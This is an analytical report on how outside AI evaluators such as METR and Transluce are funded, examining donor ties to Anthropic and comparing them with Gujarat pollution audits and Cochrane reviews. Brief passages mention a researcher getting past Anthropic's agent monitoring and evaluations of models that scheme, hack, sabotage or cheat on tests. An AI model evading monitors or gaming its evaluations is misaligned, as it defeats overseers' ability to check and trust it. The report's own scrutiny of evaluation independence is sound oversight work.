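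Under requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that the amount evaluators are paid can't depend on the results and that they must disclose financial dependence. An evaluator can therefore charge the developer it is testing and still meet the standard.

The minimum standard likely allows payment because it has to suit evaluators with different kinds of income. A ban would exclude any evaluator that couldn't raise enough money from donors or governments. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR, Transluce and Apollo, want both nonprofit and for-profit auditors and want the field to grow quickly. They say the field should "urgently" explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until one of those models is ready, forbidding fees would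 probably leave fewer evaluators.

The people who wrote the standard also stood to benefit from a flexible one. Conrad Stosz, AEF-1's first-named author, is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum, according to NPR. Transluce's policy goes further than requirement 2.3 appears to demand, so there is no sign that he wrote a weak rule to suit his employer. But METR's ban and Transluce's disclosures both meet that requirement, so readers can infer little about who pays an evaluator from its compliance. Adan and colleagues object instead that well-equipped organisations have drafted most such standards and may have assumed resources that poorer evaluators lack.

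### Can disclosure replace refusal?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reasonably argues that disclosure makes possible bias more visible and easier to manage, but someone still has to manage it. A regulator that knows about the 32% from Anthropic's employees could ask a second evaluator to check Transluce's work on Anthropic. An ordinary reader can only trust the report a little less, without knowing how much to discount it.

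Transluce has to disclose a developer's funding when it publishes findings about that developer's models, so it could not have accepted Epoch's secrecy clause for FrontierMath and then published scores for OpenAI's models. Refusing the commission would have stopped OpenAI from owning the problems or seeing most of the solutions, but Transluce's policy would not have.

Disclosure is also a weaker safeguard when the payments are large. Suppose an evaluator earns 60% of its income from one developer and finds a serious fault in that developer's model. If the evaluator understates the fault, readers won't learn how serious it is from the 60% figure. Disclosing the income won't help the evaluator pay its staff if the developer leaves, either.

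Transluce's policy has no cap on developer money. The lab could earn 90% of its revenue from developers and still comply if it published the figure and followed the other rules. A cap on the combined money from any one developer and its employees would protect Transluce better. With a 10% cap, for example, it could lose all the money from one such group and keep operating with modest cuts. To meet this cap, Transluce would have to replace most of the gifts from Anthropic employees, but it could still accept the 6% from OpenAI employees.

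With a cap like that, disclosure could reasonably replace a complete ban on employee gifts, but it is a poor substitute for refusing large fees from the company being tested. Transluce has not yet had to apply its policy to such fees, because it has not carried out a paid evaluation.

Voluntary disclosure also penalises the most open evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* could map only the funding that evaluators and funders had revealed. An evaluator that reports 38% therefore looks more compromised than one that reports nothing, even if the second gets most of its income from developers. The Forum could correct this by requiring every evaluator that claims to meet AEF-1 to publish the same figure each year, along with the share of income from its largest source.

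## Shared donors and shared views among AI evaluators

A few foundations and funds support many of the groups that test AI models, and some of the people behind these funders have invested in Anthropic. Critics have used these links to argue that METR can't judge Anthropic fairly. Even if every evaluator published the share of its income that came from its largest source, readers would still need to know how many evaluators had the same one.

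The links are mostly real, but critics tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first, that donors dictate findings, has no public evidence to support it. The second, that donors choose which risks evaluators test, is partly true. The third, that donors and evaluators who think alike miss the same things, is plausible but very hard to measure.

### Mapping the funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations, of which outside evaluators ran only about 166, or roughly two per system card. Some of these evaluators test models for more than one developer, so one evaluator's mistake could distort what the public knows about several companies.

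The study found that funding for these evaluations is more concentrated than chance would produce. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 20 evaluators with two funders each, and 40 funders in all. If the evaluators had picked their funders at random, each funder would support one evaluator on average, and it would be very unusual for any funder to support more than five. If one supported ten, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

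This standard is easy to meet, though, because a foundation that buys malaria nets was never likely to pay for tests of AI deception. Donors who specialise in AI would dominate the field even if none of them wanted to control it. The result shows that the overlap is real, but not whether it affects anyone's conclusions. A count of evaluations also doesn't show how much each one mattered, since a developer can cite ten quick benchmark scores alongside one long outside investigation.

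Evaluators and funders don't disclose all of the field's funding. The field is more concentrated than it looks if the undisclosed money comes from the same few foundations, and less concentrated if it comes from dozens of unrelated individuals. Some of it could also come from developers, as Epoch's contract with OpenAI showed.

Dependence on a few donors hurts most when a large one stops giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given Redwood about $25 million over the years. The fall may look worse than it was, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once, and Redwood still had $6.5 million in assets. But an organisation with hundreds of ordinary donors would rarely see its revenue fall that far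 in one year.

Short grants can cause problems even when they arrive reliably. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on time-limited resources, such as research grants and credits. AI systems need continued monitoring after release, which a team can't provide if it breaks up when its grant ends.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through the foundation Good Ventures, which is Coefficient Giving's main funder. The couple moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting summarised in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million by November 2025, and later that it was at most 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising, 0.8% would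 be worth about $7.7 billion.

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally from the shares because they gave them to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Epoch, rather than METR, is probably the evaluator most exposed to this, because about 96% of its disclosed donations come from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that Epoch's own AI shares are part of a diversified portfolio.

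Coefficient Giving also has a family connection to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* finds no evidence that his job directly influenced the grantmaker's decisions, but criticizes the lack of any mechanism to prevent such influence.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a more direct tie. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Longview Philanthropy, another METR supporter, has directed $198 million towards reducing AI risk, but it pools money from different donors, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of those donors own shares in a developer.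 The newsletter's figures need some caution, because it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

Much more money with ties to Anthropic may be coming. In January 2026, the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the newsletter projects could come to $37.8 billion. METR bans gifts from developers' employees, so it could not take this money directly from the founders. But if they endowed a foundation and let its staff choose the recipients, a grant to METR would arguably not be "at the direction of" an Anthropic employee.

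### The September dispute over METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR as an example. Two days later, Bass (2026) alleged on X that METR depended financially on the growth of Anthropic's shares and was "on Anthropic's payroll". The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos covered the allegation but did not check whether it was true.

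Moskovitz replied that the Anthropic shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. Neither reply addresses the complaint that the evaluators' donors have more to give when Anthropic does well, though Bass's argument has bigger problems in its later steps.

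| Step in Bass's argument | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz's charity holds a large stake in Anthropic | Moskovitz confirms the shares, and Forbes estimates their value |
| The stake is most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unconfirmed, and probably a little too high |
| Good Ventures' money supports METR | METR doesn't list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as a donor |
| METR therefore protects Anthropic | None |

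Good Ventures' latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments together and doesn't list Anthropic separately. If the filing predates the jump in Anthropic's value and Good Ventures' other assets have held steady, a $7.7 billion stake would now be a little under half of the foundation's assets.

The argument depends most on whether this money reaches METR. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR treats that grant as separate from its own funding. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its 17 donors, and the three 2024 grants that Impala traced came from other organisations.

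In a call for proposals for better AI tests, Open Philanthropy wrote that several benchmarks it had funded in an earlier round were already in use on new models. A footnote gives METR's "task families" (groups of related tasks) as an example. This seems to imply that Open Philanthropy paid for them, but it could have paid other people who built tasks for METR's collection, rather than METR itself.

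Coefficient Giving has therefore probably not donated directly to METR since METR became a separate organisation. Its money could still have reached METR through an intermediary, because the donors behind more than half of METR's 2024 contributions are not publicly known. The 2022 grant matters little even if METR received all $1.5 million of it, since that is about 2% of what donors promised METR in the six months to August 2026.

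A grant from Coefficient Giving would also give METR only a weak reason to protect Anthropic's share price. If a harsh METR report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, a $7.7 billion stake would lose $385 million, or roughly 2% of the foundation's assets on the figures above. The foundation could still afford to fund METR many times over. METR would put its funding at far greater risk by annoying the people who run the foundation than by shrinking its endowment.

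Bass also argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, and that the network around METR profits from making AI sound frightening. He can therefore explain a mild report as METR protecting Anthropic and an alarming one as METR creating hype, so no report METR could publish would count against his argument.

Leicht makes a more careful version of the point about hype in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, arguing that alarming findings can suit developers because a model that can scheme or hack also sounds impressive. Developers can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in their system cards.

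If Leicht is right, a METR report that an Anthropic model is dangerously capable is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. METR's findings about the company's failings are better evidence. When a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitoring of its agents with modest effort, the result made Anthropic look careless, which would not help its marketing.

### Friends and former colleagues

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticises METR on grounds that don't depend on who funds it. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself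 from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the same standard.

This is the best-supported of the criticisms, because METR supplied the evidence. Refusing developer payment does nothing to solve the problem, because a researcher who refuses a developer's money might still hesitate to embarrass a friend who works there.

METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't mitigate, but if it says only that some staff have friends at AI companies, readers can't tell whether those staff assessed their friends' employers. METR could include that information in each report without naming anyone.

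In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), Bak-Coleman extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, which by then had twelve members. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. His examples include Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI and Longview, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who used to advise Transluce.

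Bak-Coleman then uses METR's version of the "reasonable person" test: whether an outsider who knew the full details of potential conflicts among METR's staff would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a group called "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator.

He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charities and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's conduct, and that oversight also needs the public to see it as legitimate.

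METR wrote its test for staff who work on an assessment, while Bak-Coleman applies it to donors and to a whole network. The extension is fair, but the result then depends on details that a diagram of connections leaves out. A reasonable reader might distrust an evaluator that gets nearly all its donations from one funder with a tie to Anthropic, but not care that METR received $220,000 in 2023 from a fund at Longview, where the head of a different evaluator used to work.

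The comparison with oil is also imperfect because some donors who fund AI evaluations fear that AI will kill everyone, whereas oil investors don't usually fund charities out of a similar fear about oil. These AI donors have a reason to want harsh reports as well as a financial reason to want mild ones. It is hard to say which reason is stronger, and it probably varies from donor to donor.

Bak-Coleman's point about legitimacy doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because people who distrust the whole network may reject even an accurate report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could probably meet that standard while sharing an office with the company's staff, so meeting it is unlikely to persuade Bak-Coleman.

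### Do donors dictate findings?

No public evidence shows that a donor has changed an evaluator's conclusions. The best test would be an evaluator that depends on an investor in a company it judges, and SaferAI comes close. It rates the safety practices of AI developers, including Anthropic, in which Jaan Tallinn has invested. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its rating methods.

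SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among twelve companies, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so Tallinn's money has not secured consistent praise. The ranking can't show whether Anthropic came first because of favouritism or because it has better safety practices than its rivals.

METR has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Its estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up came out less than two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented the two as at odds. Leicht's point applies here too, because rapid progress may also please investors, but the timing must still have been unwelcome.

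Donors also have fewer ways to influence a report than developers do. Nothing suggests that METR's donors see drafts before publication, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Most of them have also already promised their money by the time METR writes a report. A donor could still influence an evaluator without giving instructions, if the evaluator's staff guessed what the donor wanted and hoped for another grant. Outsiders would see no sign of that, so the evidence can't rule it out.

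### Do donors choose which risks evaluators test?

Critics have a better case when they argue that donors influence what evaluators measure. Open Philanthropy called for more demanding tests of AI agents because it was worried about catastrophes that could threaten billions of lives. According to a footnote in that call, the British and American government institutes used LAB-Bench (biology tasks), Cybench (hacking tasks) and METR's tasks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. If Open Philanthropy paid for these benchmarks, as the text implies, one private funder's priorities helped determine what two governments measured.

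Coefficient Giving has become more active since then. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes its May 2026 job advertisement, which described a shift towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". It would identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and help them start organisations to fill those gaps. This is a sensible way to build a small field quickly, but it means one grantmaker decides what counts as a gap.

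Applicants rejected by Coefficient Giving may have no other source of funding. After it declined his request for $1 million, the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder". He had a reason to complain, and the project may have deserved to be rejected, but Coefficient Giving has itself published a post arguing that AI safety needs more funders.

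METR has more say over its own work. It chose to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors to support the plan. Donors can still influence a field in which every evaluator chooses its own work, because only the evaluators whose interests match the donors' will grow.

The better-known specialists, such as Apollo and SecureBio, concentrate on severe risks. Brundage and colleagues note that all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are based in the United States or the United Kingdom, so people in other countries have had little say in what these evaluators look for.

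Outside researchers also test for more ordinary harms, such as bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports that developers released with their models with 248 outside evaluations, and found that the outside evaluations covered these harms more broadly and rigorously. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining.

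Donors who fear catastrophe have therefore not stopped other researchers from studying everyday harms. Their money has mostly helped evaluators of catastrophic risk hire full-time staff and build relationships with developers. If those risks are as serious as the donors believe, the money is well spent. But researchers who study bias may need inside access too. The same study found that only developers can authoritatively report on matters such as the source of their training data and who moderated their content. A wider range of donors could fund some of these researchers to seek that access.

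### Do like-minded evaluators share blind spots?

Evaluators can share a blind spot without anyone pressuring them. People who think AI may soon be catastrophic are more likely to apply to METR, which says the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings", and their friends and donors may well agree with them. If they all held the same mistaken assumption, they would reinforce it in each other, and a second evaluator from the same network would be a poor check on the first.

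In METR's best-known experiment, a randomised controlled trial in 2025, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. The result is useful evidence here because it contradicted what people expected, and METR itself called it surprising.

This finding fits badly with the view that AI is about to speed up its own development, which is one of the main reasons to fear losing control of it. METR put the finding at the top of its website. If METR's donors or shared beliefs determined what it published, this is the sort of result it would have withheld or explained away.

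The 19% figure comes from tools that are now more than a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is to programmers in late 2026. A new trial would tend to understate the benefit of AI, because programmers have been withholding the tasks they expect it to help with most.

According to Backlist, METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI at work. A survey can reach far more people than a trial, but it relies on people's own judgement, which was too optimistic in the 2025 trial.

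The trial shows that METR will publish a result that contradicts its expectations, at least when the result is clear. METR could still have blind spots, because an experiment can only correct beliefs that someone thought to test. Its judgements about sabotage or loss of control are also harder to correct this way, because researchers can't run randomized trials of catastrophes.

METR could make its shared assumptions easier to see by asking its staff and some outside sceptics to record their predictions before each study. If the results were less alarming than the staff expected nine times out of ten, readers would have good reason to discount the staff's views on questions that no experiment can settle. If the results were more alarming than expected about as often as they were less alarming, critics would need another explanation for their disagreement with METR.

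## Pollution audits and medical reviews: tests of who pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran an experiment in which factories could no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors, and false reports fell by about 80%. In medicine, studies sponsored by drug companies favour the companies' products more often than other studies do. Both findings support limiting a company's control over its testers' income, but neither shows that testers must depend on donations. Donations and grants carry their own risk. Cochrane, a medical network that refuses drug-company money, lost 19 of its 52 review groups in 2023 when the British government stopped funding those in the UK.

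### Auditors chosen and paid by factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the regulator to ban firms that filed inaccurate reports.

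Audit prices were a sign that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors would have lost money doing all the work, so many presumably skipped measurements and made up results.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

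- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

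Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers), but the colleges found that 59% were over it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
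| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Even under the new rules, auditors reported far more readings in this range than the colleges found, so some auditors were still making up numbers.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

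The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

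### Why the experiment doesn't isolate payment

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package because their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail without the others. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if a central pool paid the fees. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

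Two further results suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy can make auditors more accurate without changing who pays them. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although the auditors' money came from the same pool before and after. And when the colleges had recently re-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, even though those plants still chose and paid it. Duflo and colleagues call the second result tentative, and neither result comes from a randomised comparison.

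They cite a study by Strobl and Xia that comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia compared the credit ratings that companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is what one would expect if fees influenced judgement, although the agencies could also differ in other ways.

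The reformed auditors in Gujarat received a fee for each audit, almost twice the going rate. The fees came from a pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study, not from the plants, and no plant could choose its auditor or withhold the fee. The experiment therefore supports ending a company's control over its auditor's income. METR does this by refusing developer payment, but an evaluator could also collect fees from a pool that developers don't control, as several proposals for AI evaluation would allow.

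### Drug companies and their studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared medical studies by who paid for them. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table shows how studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or medical device differed from the rest.

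| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 27% more often | 17% to 37% more | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 34% more often | 19% to 51% more | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 37% more often | 36% less to 193% more | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 17% less often | 2% to 30% less | 6 |

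If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure on harms is too uncertain to be useful. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work and low on conclusions.

These comparisons can't prove that sponsorship causes favourable results, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. A company might pay mainly for trials of products it has good reason to think will work, and those trials would do better even if everyone involved was honest. It might instead compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

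Lundh and colleagues nevertheless wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, and attributed the gap to a bias that standard quality checks miss. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of those checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. One of the reviewers, Lisa Bero, said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". But the gap would also remain after the quality checks if companies were good at choosing treatments that were likely to succeed.

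The last row of the table is harder to explain that way, because it compares each study's conclusion with its own data, and a better drug should improve both. The result suggests that some sponsored researchers interpret their data generously, but it is based on only six papers and the interval comes close to including no difference.

Bero also helped write Cochrane's 2014 ban on commercial sponsorship, and Cochrane published the review. She therefore had an intellectual stake in the finding, much as METR's staff have in findings about AI risk. Earlier reviews had reached similar results, so her views are less likely to explain this one.

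The medical evidence mixes studies that drug companies carry out themselves with studies they only fund. The first kind is closer to a developer's own tests in a system card than to work by a paid outsider. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with other funders too. But trials with and without a company employee among the authors differed by a similar amount, so these figures can't separate the influence of a company's money from that of its staff.

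Meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier trials, are a better match for third-party evaluation because their authors judge existing evidence. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of the industry-supported ones recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, though the same researchers had earlier found a significant one when they matched papers on the same drugs and diseases.

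### How Cochrane keeps drug companies out

Cochrane is an international network that publishes systematic reviews, which are assessments of the combined evidence from trials of a treatment. Like METR, it evaluates products whose makers would prefer a good result, and it refuses money from those companies.

Cochrane adopted limits on industry funding in 2004 after a year-long dispute. A co-chair of its steering group said that an overwhelming majority wanted a "clear separation between production of reviews and commercial sponsorship", though some members opposed the restrictions (Lenzer, 2004, *New Cochrane policy tightens limits on industry funding*).

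Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025) prohibits its groups from accepting money from commercial sources with a financial interest in the topics they review. Governments and nonprofits may fund them. An earlier version of the rules, *Commercial Sponsorship Policy* (Farquhar, Hill and colleagues, 2014), barred people from writing a review if they had worked for an interested company in the previous three years. Transluce has no such waiting period for its evaluators. The 2014 rules also prohibited all funders, commercial or not, from interfering with a review's design or delaying its publication.

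Cochrane is less strict about its authors' other ties to companies. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires the first and last authors and at least two-thirds of the team to be free of relevant financial conflicts, so up to a third can have one, such as a consultancy fee. METR has a similar problem with recruits who hold shares in developers, since both organisations need experts who have often worked with the companies they judge.

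Cochrane may also have received some company money by selling printed copies of its reviews. The 2014 policy acknowledged that the buyers were likely to be commercial and that readers might see the royalties as direct sponsorship. It therefore redirected the royalties from authors and review groups to Cochrane's central organisation. Cochrane as a whole could still earn money when a drug company bought copies of a review to hand out.

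### Cochrane's funders and the Gates grant

Cochrane's central charity publishes the Cochrane Library, its collection of reviews, and gets its core income from publishing, according to a trustees' report quoted in *News from Cochrane*, an online forum thread. Cochrane's review groups had to find their own funding. They are based in other organisations, such as universities and hospitals, which support them directly or indirectly.

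A single foundation grant has drawn more attention from critics. In September 2016, the Gates Foundation committed about $1.16 million to Cochrane (Gates Foundation, *Cochrane Collaboration*, 2016). Some critics accused the foundation of buying Cochrane's integrity. They brought up the grant again in 2018, when Cochrane published a review that they considered too favourable to vaccines against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer.

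Little evidence supports the accusation. Cochrane announced that the grant would pay for new technology to manage health data, with a focus on mothers and children, and that the work would finish in February 2017. That was more than a year before the HPV review came out.

The grant influenced what Cochrane worked on. *Next Generation Evidence System for Maternal and Child Health Evidence*, by Beecher, Mavergames and colleagues, describes the project as supporting one of the foundation's own programmes. There is better evidence that the foundation influenced the choice of subject than that it influenced any conclusions, and the same is true of the donors behind AI evaluators.

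The HPV dispute was damaging for other reasons. Peter Gøtzsche, a founding member, published a critique accusing the reviewers of missing many studies, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief defended their choices as reasonable judgements. The board then expelled Gøtzsche for his conduct, and four other members resigned in protest. In *The Cochrane Collaboration—what crisis?*, Greenhalgh (2018) argued that two expert teams can reach different findings even with identical checklists, because reviewing always involves judgement. She defended Cochrane, but noted that its work depended on philanthropists and that paying for apparently neutral science sometimes required "hard-won compromises". She gave no example of a donor changing a review.

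### When the British government stopped paying

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which distributes government money for medical research, had funded Cochrane's British groups for many years. According to Cochrane, the NIHR told them in August 2021 that the health department would end all this funding in March 2023. Cochrane thanked both bodies for their support and the long notice, and did not suggest that an unwelcome review had led to the decision.

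The groups had about 19 months to prepare, roughly as long as METR could keep operating if it spent $30 million a year and lost a donor behind a third of its recent commitments. That wasn't enough time for most of them. A *Nature* article quoted in Kalliope's thread *News from Cochrane* reported that 19 of the 52 groups producing reviews closed in March 2023. Cochrane UK, which promoted the use of Cochrane's evidence in Britain, had a separate NIHR contract that ended a year later. Cochrane said it would look for a new funder and host, but Cochrane UK's blog, Evidently Cochrane, announced that the group would close at the end of March 2024.

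Cochrane's board also approved a new model in February 2022 that moved editing from the groups to a central team. Cochrane gave stronger editorial independence as one reason, since the people who helped authors prepare a review would no longer decide whether to publish it. The loss of British funding had prompted Cochrane to rethink how it worked, so the change was probably a response to the cut as well as a reform.

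The central team struggled with the workload. Cochrane's *2023 trustees annual report* acknowledged delays and a backlog. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists 280 new and updated reviews published that year, down from 410 in 2023, and attributes the 32% drop mainly to the central team taking over work that the groups used to do. The loss of funding therefore probably contributed to the drop, but Cochrane's figures don't show how much.

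Income from the Cochrane Library rose by 2% in 2023 and 1% in 2024. This income helped keep the central charity going while many of the groups behind the reviews disappeared. An AI evaluator could likewise survive the loss of a big donor and still have to abandon much of its testing.

Selling to readers also keeps Cochrane from depending entirely on donors, but some readers have to pay. Cochrane makes its reviews free after 12 months. The same delay would be much worse for an AI evaluator, because developers would often have replaced the model by the time the public could read the report.

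### What carries over to AI

METR resembles the reformed auditors in Gujarat in who pays it, but in little else.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Donors |
| Penalty for refusing a test | Closure, loss of water and power | Closure, loss of water and power | None |
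| Re-checks by others | Rare | A random 20% of readings | No regular system |

Both the Gujarat experiment and the credit-rating study support METR's basic worry about fees. But the Gujarat experiment also assigned auditors at random, so plants couldn't choose lenient ones. A developer can still choose a lenient evaluator even if METR refuses its money.

Random assignment would also be difficult with so few organisations. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year, and the firms all did much the same job. There are only a few frontier developers, and evaluators specialise, so a random draw might send a biology specialist to test a model for deception.

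A small number of developers would also make an experiment on AI evaluators hard to interpret. Suppose six developers took part and researchers randomly gave three of them evaluators paid from a pool. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if all three received harsher reports than any of the others, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 20. Six developers would be too few to test the effects of payment, selection and re-checking separately.

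Compulsion also mattered in Gujarat. The regulator punished polluters, although some plants failed to submit audits. About 10% of the plants that did submit them had had their water or power cut off in the year before the experiment, so an honest report could cost a plant more than cleaning up. A frontier developer can usually decline an outside test or ignore the findings, and mainly risks its reputation by doing so. Better reports might therefore change its behaviour much less than they changed the plants'.

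Access is also easier in medicine than in AI. Cochrane's reviewers can work from published trials without the manufacturer's permission, while METR depends on access from the companies it judges.

The re-checks worked because everyone agreed on what to measure. The legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges took their readings at the same spot as the auditors, using the same methods. AI evaluators have no such agreed measure for most of the risks they study. Their results can depend heavily on the token budget, the tools they give the model and how they count cheating by the model.

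They could still borrow the idea for tests with clear scores. A second evaluator could re-run a random fifth of METR's tasks on the same version of a model, with the same tools and budget, and publish any differences. The second evaluator would need the developer's permission only if the model were unreleased. Re-running tasks wouldn't settle whether METR was right about something like the risk of sabotage, because two careful teams could disagree about the same evidence.

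## Paid and unpaid evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic arranged for two outside organisations to evaluate its models from inside the company. It pays Accenture, a consulting company. METR uses its own money, and has deeper access and more freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four evaluators. Unlike the terms in the Gujarat study, these weren't assigned at random, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of payment. But METR's terms have varied widely across its unpaid work, which suggests that payment explains little of the difference.

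An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Amodei proposed this arrangement on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do the same.

### Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the paid arrangement on 18 September. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, leads the work. Its staff will test what Anthropic's models can do, try to make them misbehave, check whether they act as Anthropic intends and test their safeguards. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

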